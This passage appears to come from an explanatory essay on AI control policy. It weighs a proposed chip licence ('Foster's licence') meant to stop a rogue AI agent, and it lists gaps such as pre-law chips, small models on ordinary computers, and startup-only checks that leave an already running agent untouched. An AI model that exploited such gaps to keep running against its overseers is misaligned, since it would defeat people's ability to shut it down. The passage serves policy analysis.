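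Even Foster's licence would be a crude way to stop an AI agent. A chip running an agent that has gone wrong may also be running a hospital's image analysis, and disabling the chip would stop both. The licence would not affect chips bought before the law, or small models that run on ordinary computers. If a chip checked its licence only at startup, an agent already running on it would continue. If the chip had to renew the licence regularly, an outage at the licensing authority could stop lawful work in data centres worldwide.
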